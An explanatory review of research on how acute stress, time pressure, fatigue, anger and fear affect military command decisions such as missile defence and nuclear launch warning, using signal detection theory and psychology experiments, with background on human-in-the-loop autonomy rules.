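# Emotion, Stress and Command: Human and Machine Judgement in High-Stakes Military Decisions

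## What counts as a worse decision under pressure?

In military command, people sometimes have to judge quickly whether an aircraft, a missile track or a warning on a screen is an attack, and what to do about it. They do this under stress, often tired and sometimes frightened or angry. An old worry is that these states impair judgement just when a mistake would do the most harm. Some people conclude that machines, which feel no fear and never tire, should take over part of the job. That conclusion needs separate evidence, because a frightened officer's misreading of a radar screen doesn't show how a computer would have read it. Both the worry and the conclusion also depend on what counts as a worse decision. A crew that fires too readily and a crew that cannot tell an airliner from a fighter may make the same mistake for different reasons.

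### How long a commander has

Ship and air-defence crews work to the shortest deadlines. From late 2023 the US destroyer Carney spent months in the Red Sea shooting down missiles and drones that Houthi forces fired from Yemen. Stancy's *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* reports that the crew had "just a handful of breaths" to decide whether and how to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles. The military news site Task & Purpose also measures the time to detect a missile and choose how to engage it in seconds.

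A leader told of incoming nuclear missiles has only minutes to decide how to respond. The decision passes through nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to order or withhold the use of its nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the president can authorise their use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the subject sets out the sequence. A missile from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. In that time, sensors must detect the launch, officers must assess it and brief the president in an emergency conference, and the president must choose a response, prove his identity with a code and have the order sent. Analysts put the president's share at less than 10 minutes; the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that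 works on nuclear risks, gives "at most twelve minutes".

Those figures apply only if the president wants to launch before the warheads land. As the Council on Foreign Relations points out, US forces can withstand an initial attack, and no rule requires a launch on warning. The deadline therefore depends on policy as well as on the warheads' flight time.

Time-critical command means military decisions that someone must make within seconds or minutes. This includes decisions by the destroyer's crew and by the president under missile warning. It excludes those of a crisis cabinet, the group of leaders and advisers who manage a confrontation, because they may have days to decide. John F. Kennedy's advisers argued over Soviet missiles in Cuba for most of two weeks in October 1962.

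### Stress, time pressure, fatigue and emotion

"Under pressure" covers several conditions that can occur separately. Acute stress is the body's short-term response to a threat or demand. The pulse quickens, stress hormones rise, and the response passes within minutes to an hour or two. Time pressure means that a decision is due before the person making it can gather or weigh all the evidence they would want. Fatigue is the loss of capacity that comes from long work or lost sleep. Emotions such as anger and fear are feelings about something, and they usually bring an urge to act on it.

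Time pressure, fear and fatigue can occur separately. A chess player in a five-minute game is short of time without being afraid, and a sentry at the end of a quiet double shift is tired but not rushed. In real command these conditions tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate afterwards. An experiment that hurries and frightens its subjects at once cannot show which of the two made their decisions worse. The length of the crisis also matters. Acute stress is a plausible problem for the destroyer's crew, but by the third day of a cabinet crisis lost sleep may be the bigger one.

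Handing the decision to a machine would remove fear and tiredness, but not the shortage of time. A computer works faster than a person, but if the radar has tracked a missile for eight seconds, the computer has only eight seconds of data.

Psychologists also divide emotion by its source. Integral emotion arises from the decision itself, such as an officer's fear of the attack he is assessing. Incidental emotion carries over from something unrelated, such as a quarrel at home that morning. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Vastfjall, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) notes that researchers have mostly studied the two separately, so little is known about how they combine. The distinction matters for whether a feeling should influence the decision. Fear of an incoming missile at least reflects what is at stake, while anger left over from a quarrel holds no information about the missile. Yet *Emotion and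 Rationality*, Pham's review of the evidence, found that people often mistake a leftover mood for a reaction to whatever is in front of them.

In *Emotion and Decision Making*, Lerner, Li and colleagues (2015) reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that emotions are "sometimes harmful and sometimes beneficial". Too little feeling can also make a decision worse. In psychic numbing, feeling weakens as the number of victims grows, so a million deaths may move a planner less than one death.

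### Advice, approval and delegation

A machine can be involved in a decision in two broad ways. In decision support, it informs or advises a person, who still decides. It might be a display that labels a radar track as hostile, or a large language model, which is an AI system trained on text that answers prompts with text, including advice and choices. In delegation, the machine decides and acts without a person approving that act.

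Military writers usually describe a person's role by its place in a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the machine is running. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

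The categories are less distinct than the phrases suggest. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons, a supervised weapon is a type of autonomous weapon because it can pick and engage targets with no further input. Having a human on the loop therefore already involves delegation. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. If the formation scatters before the drones arrive, a case raised in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, it is unclear whether the operator's approval still covers each tank that the drones then find and attack.

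*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that US policy does not require a human in the loop for every weapon, though many people believe it does. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also exempts some weapons from the extra review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks". US rules thus allow delegation most readily where the deadline is shortest. They are strictest for nuclear weapons, where the government's 2022 policy review promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on nuclear communications.

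The rules for conventional weapons are changing. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg story that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In June the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive, so its wording may change.

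A dead hand is a system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation if the leadership is killed or cut off. Depending on the design, it might still need a few officers to act, or it might need no one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other available evidence that should have raised doubt. It is the main reason keeping a human in the loop may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

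### Good decisions with bad endings

Decision quality is how well a choice fits the information, time and aims the decision-maker had, regardless of how it turned out. If a captain holds fire on an unclear contact that proves to be an airliner, the outcome is good whether the captain weighed the evidence well or simply froze, so the outcome alone does not show whether the decision was good.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave subjects descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles and their results, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each choice. The subjects understood that they had all the relevant information the decider had, but they still rated the same decision higher when it had turned out well. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations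 of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found that outcomes still affected the ratings.

Readers of military history can easily make the same error, because inquiries follow disasters, and an officer who reasoned just as badly but got lucky seldom faces one. A single case, good or bad, is also weak evidence of anyone's judgement. Assessing how well a person decides requires a series of decisions, some about real threats and some about harmless events.

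### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard way to score such a run. It assumes that evidence is noisy. Real attacks look more threatening than harmless events on average, but a harmless aircraft will sometimes look more threatening than a hostile one. Anyone who must answer yes or no has to choose a threshold of evidence above which to call a contact a threat.

Performance then has two parts. Sensitivity is how well a person or system tells a real threat from a harmless event. The decision threshold is how much evidence the person or system requires before treating something as a threat. Both can be worked out from the hit rate (the share of real attacks called attacks) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless events called attacks). Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the methods. The usual formulas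 are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A larger d′ means better sensitivity. When c is 0, the threshold is midway between the two kinds of event. An operator with a positive c needs stronger evidence to call an attack, and one with a negative c calls it on weaker evidence.

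Take three invented radar operators who each judge a long series of contacts, half of them real attacks.

| Operator | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 90% |
| Frightened | 97% | 25% | 2.56 | −0.60 | 86% |
| Exhausted | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |

For the calm operator, d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56, and c is 0 because the two z values cancel. For the frightened operator, the z values are about 1.88 and −0.67. Their difference is again about 2.56, but half their sum, with the sign reversed, is −0.60. The frightened operator can tell attacks from harmless contacts as well as the calm one, but has a lower threshold for raising the alarm, and so catches 7 more of every 100 attacks and raises the alarm on 15 more of every 100 harmless contacts. The exhausted operator has the same threshold as the calm one but is worse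 at telling attacks from harmless contacts.

The share of correct answers does not show any of this. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a parallel example from memory testing, in which two people both have a d′ of 2.0, but one scores 84% and the other 74%, only because the second is more willing to say yes.

The two operators need different remedies. A stricter rule of engagement, or an order to wait for a second confirmation, could restore the frightened operator's threshold. Telling the exhausted operator to be more careful would only reduce false alarms by increasing misses. That operator needs sleep, a replacement or better evidence. The US missile-warning system uses two independent kinds of sensor, such as radar and infrared satellites, to improve the evidence. In the ideal case, combining two independent sources of equal quality multiplies d′ by the square root of 2,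 which would raise it from 1.68 to about 2.38.

Real people may not behave like the invented ones. Fear might also reduce sensitivity, and tiredness might also shift the threshold; only experiments can settle that. Some errors combine a shifted threshold with reduced sensitivity. Scenario fulfilment, a term used in accounts of mistaken shootdowns, means reading new evidence as confirming the attack one already expects. If this makes every contact look a little more hostile than it should, it has the same effect as a lower threshold. Sensitivity falls as well if the crew stops taking in contrary evidence at all.

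Any fair test has to include harmless events, because a crew that drills only on real attacks can score 100% by firing at everything. The same is true of machines, and the same arithmetic applies to them. *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance* applies these two formulas to a computer model of vision.

Greater sensitivity is always better, but the best threshold depends on which error does more harm. Suppose each of the three operators faces 100 attacks and 100 harmless contacts, and a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. Counting a false alarm as 1, the exhausted operator's errors total 220, the calm operator's 110 and the frightened operator's 55, half the calm total. If a false alarm instead does ten times as much harm as a missed attack, and a missed attack counts as 1, the exhausted and calm operators still total 220 and 110, but the frightened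 operator's total rises to 253, the worst of the three.

How often attacks occur counts as much as what the errors cost. In the simplest version of the theory, the best threshold is

c = ln[(harmless events per attack) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. With attacks and harmless contacts equally common, the frightened operator's −0.60 is the right setting if a miss costs about 4.7 times as much as a false alarm. If only one contact in a hundred is an attack, a miss would have to cost about 460 times as much to justify the same setting. A readiness to fire that suits a destroyer under daily missile attack would be reckless on the same ship in quiet waters.

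Nuclear warning is the extreme case. Real attacks are so rare that even a very good detector would produce mostly false alarms, and acting on one could start a nuclear war. The harm from missing a real attack depends on which weapons would survive it. A president whose submarines could still retaliate loses much less by waiting than one whose whole arsenal is in silos, and so can demand far stronger evidence before launching.

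## What does acute stress do to judgement?

Acute stress sets off two bodily responses, one fast and one slow. In the fast response, the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, triggers the release of adrenaline and noradrenaline, and within seconds the heart speeds up and the palms sweat. In the slow response, signals pass from the brain through the pituitary gland to the adrenal glands, which release the hormone cortisol. Cortisol frees stored energy and holds back functions that can wait, such as digestion. *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (Doroc, Yadav and Murawski) reports that heart rate and sweating settle within minutes of the stressor's end, while cortisol stays high for 40 to 60 minutes. *Making decisions immediately post-stress* (Mulay, Doehring and colleagues, 2025) puts the cortisol peak roughly 20 to 40 minutes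 after the stress begins.

A destroyer crew with seconds to judge a missile decides during the first rush of adrenaline. So does a president with less than 10 minutes to answer a warning, if the warning started the stress. Most laboratory studies, as Mulay and colleagues point out, have tested people around the cortisol peak. The findings therefore apply better to an officer half an hour into an attack than to one in the first minute.

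The usual explanation of how stress changes choices involves the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports planning and flexible thinking. Stress chemicals seem to disrupt this region, so people fall back on quicker, more automatic ways of choosing. Mulay and colleagues found some support for this in a brain-scanning study of 40 volunteers, who showed less activity in part of the prefrontal cortex while choosing between gambles after about five minutes of stressful arithmetic. The team had predicted more activity, because they thought stressed people would need extra effort to stay in control, so they came up with their explanation for the decrease after seeing the result.

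Automatic responses are often habits. In the experiment reported in *Acute Stress and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), stress impaired strategies that depend on working memory, the ability to hold and update information in mind, but left simpler strategies intact. On that account, stress weakens the alternative to habit more than it strengthens habit itself. Porcelli and Delgado's review, *Stress and Decision Making* (2017), also describes a bias towards habit. The finding isn't secure, though, because Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues note in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (2024) that a recent attempt to replicate it found no increase in habitual behaviour. If it does hold, officers under stress will tend to fall back on drilled responses, which work well when the situation matches the drill and badly when it doesn't.

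The evidence on reward is even less settled. Some studies that Forbes and colleagues cite suggest that stress dulls people's response to rewards, while others suggest that it makes rewards more tempting.

### How researchers make people stressed

The standard way to induce acute stress is the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview. In Doroc and colleagues' version, a volunteer had five minutes to prepare, five minutes to persuade two stern "experts" to hire them for their dream job, and five minutes to count down aloud from 2,047 in steps of 17. For comparison, the same volunteer talked about hobbies and counted up in steps of 15 on another day, with nobody watching. A group version adds video cameras and a panel in white coats with clipboards.

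The cold pressor is a simpler test in which the volunteer holds a hand in water at 4 °C or below for up to about three minutes. This raises heart rate and blood pressure but produces less cortisol than the interview, so some researchers also film the volunteer to add social pressure. Inside a scanner, where an interview is impractical, Mulay and colleagues set sums with a time limit always shorter than the volunteer's average answering time, and continuously showed volunteers how poorly they were doing. Correct answers fell from 78% to 50%, partly because the stressful sums were also harder.

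Not everyone has a stress response to these methods. Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, found a cortisol response in only 53% of the people they put through the group interview, although the procedure usually produces one in 70 to 80%. The group average can therefore hide a larger effect on the people who did respond. None of these methods separates fear from anger, which may push choices in different directions.

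### Memory, flexibility and self-control

The broadest evidence concerns the mental abilities that people use to make decisions. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants. It measured each effect as g, the difference between stressed and calm groups in standard deviations. A g of −0.20 means that the stressed group scored a fifth of a standard deviation worse.

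| Ability | What it involves | Effect of stress (g) | Chance that a random stressed person outscores a random calm one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | −0.20 | 44% |
| Cognitive flexibility | Switching to a new rule | −0.30 | 42% |
| Cognitive inhibition | Ignoring distracting information | −0.21 | 44% |
| Response inhibition | Holding back a prompted action | +0.30 | 58% |

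The last column converts g into a probability, assuming scores are normally distributed. If stress had no effect, the probability would be 50%. By that measure, all four effects are modest. Some are also better supported than others. The working-memory estimate comes from 34 studies, but the flexibility estimate comes from six, with 280 people in total, and the true gain in response inhibition could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.57.

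An officer on watch has to keep several radar tracks in mind, ignore irrelevant chatter and abandon a first interpretation when new data contradict it. Stress made people somewhat worse at laboratory versions of all three tasks. Poorer flexibility could plausibly contribute to scenario fulfilment, though none of these studies tested this. Stress also improved response inhibition, which is harder to reconcile with the popular idea that stressed people are trigger-happy. But in the laboratory, response inhibition usually means not pressing a key when a stop signal appears, which is very different from holding fire on an aircraft.

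Acute stress impaired working memory much more when people had a lot to remember. The effect was −0.30 with a heavy memory load and −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, with a lighter one. Shields and colleagues estimated an effect of −0.52 in the most tightly controlled studies with a heavy load, so looser methods in other studies may have hidden part of the impairment.

Their comparison with cortisol pills also indicates that stress does harm partly through routes other than cortisol. Volunteers given cortisol showed no overall impairment, even though a large dose can raise the hormone about 50 times as much as ordinary stress does. One possible route is the immune system's inflammatory signals, which rise later than cortisol and are known to impair working memory.

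### Risk and patience

Memory tests measure only part of what goes into a decision. A 2016 meta-analysis by Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand directly examined decisions under uncertainty. According to Mulay and colleagues, it found that stress increased risk taking, especially where taking risks was a losing strategy. Parslow and Rose report that it found no statistically significant influence of timing, age or sex.

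Experiments on stress and risk taking have produced conflicting results. Parslow and Rose tabulated 16 earlier studies that resembled theirs. Eight found more risk taking under stress in at least some participants, six found more caution in at least some, and 15 found no significant effect on at least one group or measure. When a study tests men and women, gains and losses, and strong and weak cortisol responders separately, chance alone will sometimes produce an apparent effect in one of these subgroups or conditions.

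Timing might explain some of the conflict. In *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner*, Bendahan, Goette and colleagues (2016) offered 352 people a choice between a certain 10 Swiss francs and a lottery for 20, and asked how likely a win had to be for them to take the lottery. Different groups answered immediately after the stress, or 20 or 45 minutes after it began. People tested immediately after stress accepted lower odds than calm people did, but there was no difference at the later times. In a second game, taking the lottery also cost another person 10 francs, and stressed players showed less regard for that person.

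In the scanner experiment, Mulay and colleagues also tested people immediately after stress, but people chose the risky option less often after stress (37.1% of the time) than after the calm condition (40.9%). The stressors and gambles differed between the two studies, so both results may be right, but together they don't let us predict what a stressed person will do in the first minutes.

A shift towards or away from risk also doesn't necessarily make a decision worse. In the scanner experiment, the safe and risky options were worth the same on average. In the Swiss game, anyone who demands better than even odds gives up money on average, so taking slightly more risk could have raised their winnings. Willingness to gamble is more like the decision threshold than like sensitivity.

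Parslow and Rose tried to separate a change in taste for risk from an increase in mistakes, which can look alike. A very cautious person who starts choosing carelessly will seem bolder, because most of the mistakes they can make are towards more risk. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that they published the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. In it, 194 students each made 20 choices between two coin tosses. The prize for tails on one toss rose from each choice to the next, so anyone who preferred that toss at a low prize should have preferred it at every higher one. Switching back counted as a mistake.

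Stress had no detectable effect on either measure. Stressed students chose the safer toss 13.2 times on average and calm students 12.7 times. Stressed students made 1.6 reversals and calm students 2.0, so the stressed group was if anything slightly more consistent. In the paper's analysis, the data were about 12 times more likely if stress had no effect than if it increased risk taking, and about 13 times more likely than if it increased mistakes. This is fairly good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a small one, because the design had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.47 standard deviations, and the effects on memory and flexibility in the table are all smaller than that.

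Impatience might matter to a commander as much as risk, because waiting for a second confirmation means giving up the chance to act now. Psychologists measure it as delay discounting, the rate at which a reward loses value the longer one must wait for it. The usual formula is

SV = A ÷ (1 + kD)

where SV is what the reward is worth to the person now, A is the amount, D is the delay and k is the person's discount rate. Someone with a k of 0.5 per month values €40 in a month at about €27 today and will turn down €20 now to get it. Someone with a k of 1.5 values it at €16 and takes the €20.

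If stress made people impatient, it would raise k. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies seemed to show this, but most of those studies did not induce stress in a laboratory, and many instead asked people how stressful their lives were. Forbes and colleagues kept only experiments that induced acute stress, which left 11 studies with 14 effects, and found no overall difference (−0.18, 95% interval −0.57 to 0.20). The interval is wide enough to allow a modest effect in either direction. Still, the common belief that stress makes people favour immediate rewards has little experimental support, at least for money.

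### Choices with a right answer

Some experiments score choices as better or worse, so they can show whether stress makes people decide worse, unlike tests of preference, which have no correct answers. In *Effects of Acute Stress on Decision Making*, 56 students played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn from wins and losses which decks of cards pay off. Those who had been through the Trier test made less profitable choices than those who hadn't.

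Shields, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence*, got the opposite result with a different test. They gave 119 students problems that included judging how much they really knew and answering consistently when a question was reworded. Stress improved scores by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, though the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.79. Scores also varied more in the stressed group, so some people probably gained much more than others. The researchers suggest that a bad mood can make people more analytical, but add that someone under stress may know the better choice and still not make it.

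Doroc and colleagues gave 42 people puzzles with objectively correct answers. Each puzzle listed the weights and values of eight items, and players had 40 seconds to decide whether any combination would reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Among the 27 people whose cortisol rose, accuracy was 1.7 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the size of the cortisol response. They solved about 80% of the puzzles correctly overall, so the average loss was small.

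Most of the drop in accuracy came on puzzles that used up the full 40 seconds, where accuracy was 5.7 points lower in the stress session, or roughly one extra wrong answer in 18. On the other puzzles the difference was about one point and could have been chance. Stress combined with a deadline, as in time-critical command, may therefore do more harm than stress alone. Pursuit's *Stressed and rushed?*, the team's own summary for general readers, presents this as the main finding, but the study supports it less firmly than that. The researchers had not preregistered the study, and they noticed the pattern while analysing the data. Stress also made people slightly more likely to run out of time, so the puzzles that timed out were not a random sample on which to compare stressed and calm players.

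When time ran out, people with larger cortisol responses were less inclined to answer "yes", and their performance suffered most on puzzles that did have a solution. A warning officer who made the same error, missing something that was there, would overlook an attack rather than raise a false alarm. But a tendency to answer "no" to a hard puzzle may not carry over to a radar screen, where the easy answer could be "hostile".

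Time pressure can distort choices even without a stressor such as a mock interview, so calming a decision-maker would not remove that distortion. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* reports experiments in which hurried people depended more on whether the options were worded as gains or losses. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at less of the information.

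### The inverted-U curve

Many accounts of performance under pressure rely on an upside-down U curve. People are sluggish with too little arousal, overwhelmed with too much, and perform best at a level in between, which is lower for harder tasks. Textbooks call this pattern the Yerkes-Dodson law, after the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who published the experiment behind it in 1908.

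Yerkes and Dodson trained mice to enter a white box and avoid a black one, where the mice got an electric shock. As Dartmouth's *Retitling Stress* describes, the researchers varied the strength of the shock and changed the brightness of the boxes to make them easier or harder to tell apart. Stronger shocks sped up learning on the easiest version, but a medium shock worked best on the harder ones.

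The original curve describes how fast mice learned a habit when punished for mistakes. Nobody measured their arousal or tested how well they performed a task they already knew, which is what a trained crew does. According to *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships* (2005), some groups had only two mice, and the original paper contained no statistical analysis.

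Later tests have mostly failed to support the Yerkes-Dodson curve. The Learning Scientists' *Yerkes-Dodson* reports that when researchers repeated the experiment with chicks and kittens, learning never slowed as the shocks grew stronger. In people, very few studies find anything like the curve, and far more find that performance falls as stress rises. *From mice to music* (2026), which reviews the use of the idea in music psychology, also found a lack of empirical support.

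The curve is hard to refute because it can fit almost any result. Subjects who do better under stress can be placed to the left of the peak, and those who do worse to the right. The curve could be tested only if someone fixed the position of the peak in advance, and nobody has done that for a radar operator or a president. A bored watchkeeper might still do better with a little more arousal, but most of the stress experiments can't settle that because they compare stress with calm, not with boredom.

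### From students to commanders

The most obvious difference between these experiments and war is the severity of the stress. Shields and colleagues graded stressors on a five-step scale and found that the harm to working memory grew by about 0.13 of a standard deviation with each step. The top step included 90 minutes of chilling to the point of hypothermia and an hour of mock captivity as a prisoner of war. It is reasonable to expect real combat to do more harm still, but the data don't show that the harm keeps growing at the same rate, and multiplying a laboratory effect by a guess at how much worse combat feels would produce a meaningless number.

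The stress in laboratory studies is also mostly incidental to the task, coming from something like an earlier mock interview, while an officer's stress comes from the suspected missile he has to judge. If stress concentrates attention on its own cause, as one leading theory holds, it might hurt a student's puzzle-solving but sharpen the officer's attention to the suspected missile. It might equally make him miss everything else, including signs that it is an airliner. Few of these experiments made the stressor part of the decision, so they can't show whether stress would help or hurt the officer's judgement.

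The volunteers also differed from military personnel. Most were healthy students of about 20, playing for small sums (70 Australian cents for each correct puzzle). To isolate the effect of stress, Doroc and colleagues excluded anyone who worked night shifts or was going through a stressful period, and the competence experiment by Shields and colleagues excluded people who had major sleep problems or drank more than eight caffeinated drinks a day. These exclusions were sensible, but they would rule out much of a warship's crew. Armed forces also select and train people for pressure, which could make them more resistant to stress than students, and only studies of soldiers can show by how much.

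Small average effects can still matter. A service that makes thousands of such judgements would notice an accuracy loss of 2 points, and a single additional error involving nuclear weapons could be catastrophic. But an average is a poor guide to how any particular person will react. The group differences in memory and flexibility are small compared with the differences between individuals, and a nuclear decision may rest with one president, whose reaction to stress nobody has measured.

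## Do anger and fear push decisions in particular directions?

The appraisal-tendency framework, which Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed in 2000, predicts that fear makes people see more risk and avoid it, and that anger does the opposite. Psychologists had long assumed that all unpleasant feelings make people more pessimistic about whatever they judge next. Most stress experiments don't separate fear from anger, so the two effects could cancel out in their results.

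### How an emotion could carry over

Lerner and Tiedens (2006), in *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker*, explain how anger and fear could push decisions in particular directions. Each emotion comes with its own interpretation of events, which psychologists call an appraisal. Angry people usually feel sure what happened, blame someone else for it and believe they can still do something about it. Frightened people are unsure what is happening and feel they have little control over it. These appraisals outlast the event that caused them and affect later judgements, even unrelated ones, until the original problem is resolved. Dangers seem greater when they are uncertain and hard to control, so anger should make them seem smaller and fear should do the opposite.

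On this account, an officer's anger about a missile that hit another ship yesterday would make him surer of his reading of today's radar track and more confident that he can deal with it. An officer frightened by the same attack would feel less sure what the track is and less able to control what happens next.

Some experiments support individual steps. In one that Lerner and Tiedens describe, angry people judged the defendant in an unrelated case more harshly, but only if the person who had angered them had gone unpunished. Lu, Xie and Zhang (2013), in *Focusing on appraisals*, found that anger lowered people's perception of driving risks, that fear raised it, and that appraisals accounted for the difference.

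Angry people are optimistic mostly about themselves. In another experiment, they expected more traffic jams in Boston than sad people did. Lerner and Tiedens conclude that angry people foresee plenty of trouble but expect to come through it. We therefore can't predict from the framework whether an angry officer will call an unclear contact hostile, because he may expect an attack and still underestimate the danger to his own ship. The effect of fear on his decision is just as hard to predict. Fear should make an attack seem more likely, but for a frightened officer who wants to avoid risk, firing and waiting are both dangerous.

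Anger also seems to make people think less carefully. When assigning blame in fictional lawsuits, angry people used fewer of the informative details. In other experiments they relied more on stereotypes and paid less attention to the quality of an argument. Ignoring evidence would reduce an officer's sensitivity, whereas overconfidence might only shift the decision threshold. A busy crew might be less affected by anger. In one study, angry people granted less welfare assistance than sad people, but the difference vanished when participants had to keep their minds on something else.

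### From students to a frightened country

Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, tested the framework in four studies. In one, 75 students answered a well-known problem that asks them to choose between two programmes to fight a disease threatening 600 lives. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both would save the same number on average. Students with fearful temperaments tended to prefer the certain option, and students with angry temperaments were more willing to gamble. In a study of 601 students, angry people were more optimistic than fearful people about events in their own future, such as having a heart attack or marrying someone wealthy. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

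Comparing people by temperament can't show that anger or fear itself changes their judgement, since angry people may differ from fearful ones in other ways. Lerner and Keltner therefore induced anger and fear in their fourth study, and the angry people were again more optimistic than the frightened ones.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 let researchers test the idea on a danger that people really feared. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) studied a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. According to Carnegie Mellon News' *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*, the researchers first questioned people nine days after the attacks, then eight weeks later randomly assigned them to news clips chosen to provoke either fear or anger. Fear raised people's estimates of the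 risk from terrorism and their plans to take precautions, and anger lowered both. *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) returned to the sample a year later and again found that anger produced more optimistic estimates than fear.

Carpenter (2003) reported in *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* that anger also increased support for deporting foreigners without valid visas, and that fear led people to favour a more conciliatory foreign policy.

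The angry group's lower estimates were closer to the truth. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reported that people put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the next year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. Both figures were far too high. If people had underestimated the danger instead, anger would have made their estimates less accurate.

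The link between fear and conciliation looks less simple in later work. In *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) used a national telephone survey to separate feeling anxious from believing that the threat was serious. People who felt more anxious tended to support military action less, while people who perceived a greater threat tended to want retaliation more. A leader's advisers could therefore become more warlike because they think an attack is likely, even if they are no more afraid.

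Wayne (2023), in *Terrified or Enraged?*, induced anger and fear in a preregistered experiment with 5,499 American adults. Most participants read an invented but realistic news report of a terrorist attack that had killed at least two people. Some then wrote about aspects of terrorism that made them angry, and others about aspects that frightened or reassured them. Anger and fear both increased support for retaliation. Only anger increased the wish to punish the attackers for its own sake rather than to prevent another attack. A frightened public may therefore also want retaliation, but for a different reason, and might be easier than an angry one to satisfy with other ways of preventing attacks.

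### What survived replication

The first of the original studies had only 75 participants, and some of the 2001 results narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (2025), Lu, Efendic and Feldman repeated the first three studies as a registered report, in which reviewers approve the methods before data collection. They questioned 780 American online workers about their temperaments, their expectations and their choice in an updated version of the disease problem. They left out the fourth study, so the replication doesn't test whether making someone angry or afraid changes their judgement.

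| What people judged or chose | Angrier people | More fearful people | Same as in 2001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain option or gamble | Gambled more | No detectable difference | Anger yes, fear no |
| Their future overall | More optimistic | Less optimistic | Yes |
| Good events | More optimistic | Less optimistic | Yes |
| Bad events | Less optimistic | Less optimistic | Fear yes, anger no |
| Events whose certainty and controllability were ambiguous | More optimistic | Less optimistic | Yes |
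| Events that were clearer in those respects | No detectable difference | Less optimistic | Fear yes, anger no |

The title of Chambers's (2024) peer-review recommendation, *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, is a fair summary. The researchers in the reviewed study also tested hope, which should have had similar effects to fear because both involve uncertainty and a lack of control. Instead, hopeful people were more optimistic, including about ambiguous events.

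Anger went with optimism only when Lu and colleagues compared people who were equally fearful and equally happy, as the analysis in the table does by adjusting each emotion for the others. Angry people also tended to be fearful (a correlation of 0.54) and unhappy, and without the adjustment, angrier people were slightly less optimistic about their future (a correlation of −0.15). A commander under attack may well be angry and frightened at once, and the adjusted result is little help in predicting what such a person will do. The link between anger and gambling did not depend on the adjustment, but it was small (a correlation of 0.10).

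The result for bad events matters most to a warning officer, because an attack is a bad event. Angry people were more pessimistic about such events, which is the opposite of the clips' effect on Americans' estimates of terrorism. The two studies differ too much to show why. One measured temperament and asked about misfortunes such as cancer and car theft, while the study with the clips provoked a passing emotion and asked about terrorism, the subject that had provoked it.

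Fear has a larger effect in the wider literature than in the replication. A meta-analysis of 68 independent samples (9,544 people) found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear and caution, meaning that more fearful people tended to take fewer risks and judge risks to be greater. If both fear and caution follow a bell curve, someone with above-average fear has about a 57% chance of being more cautious than average, compared with 50% if there were no link. Results varied greatly between studies, and the researchers could explain only part of the variation. The link was stronger in people with clinical anxiety and in tasks with tangible stakes such as money.

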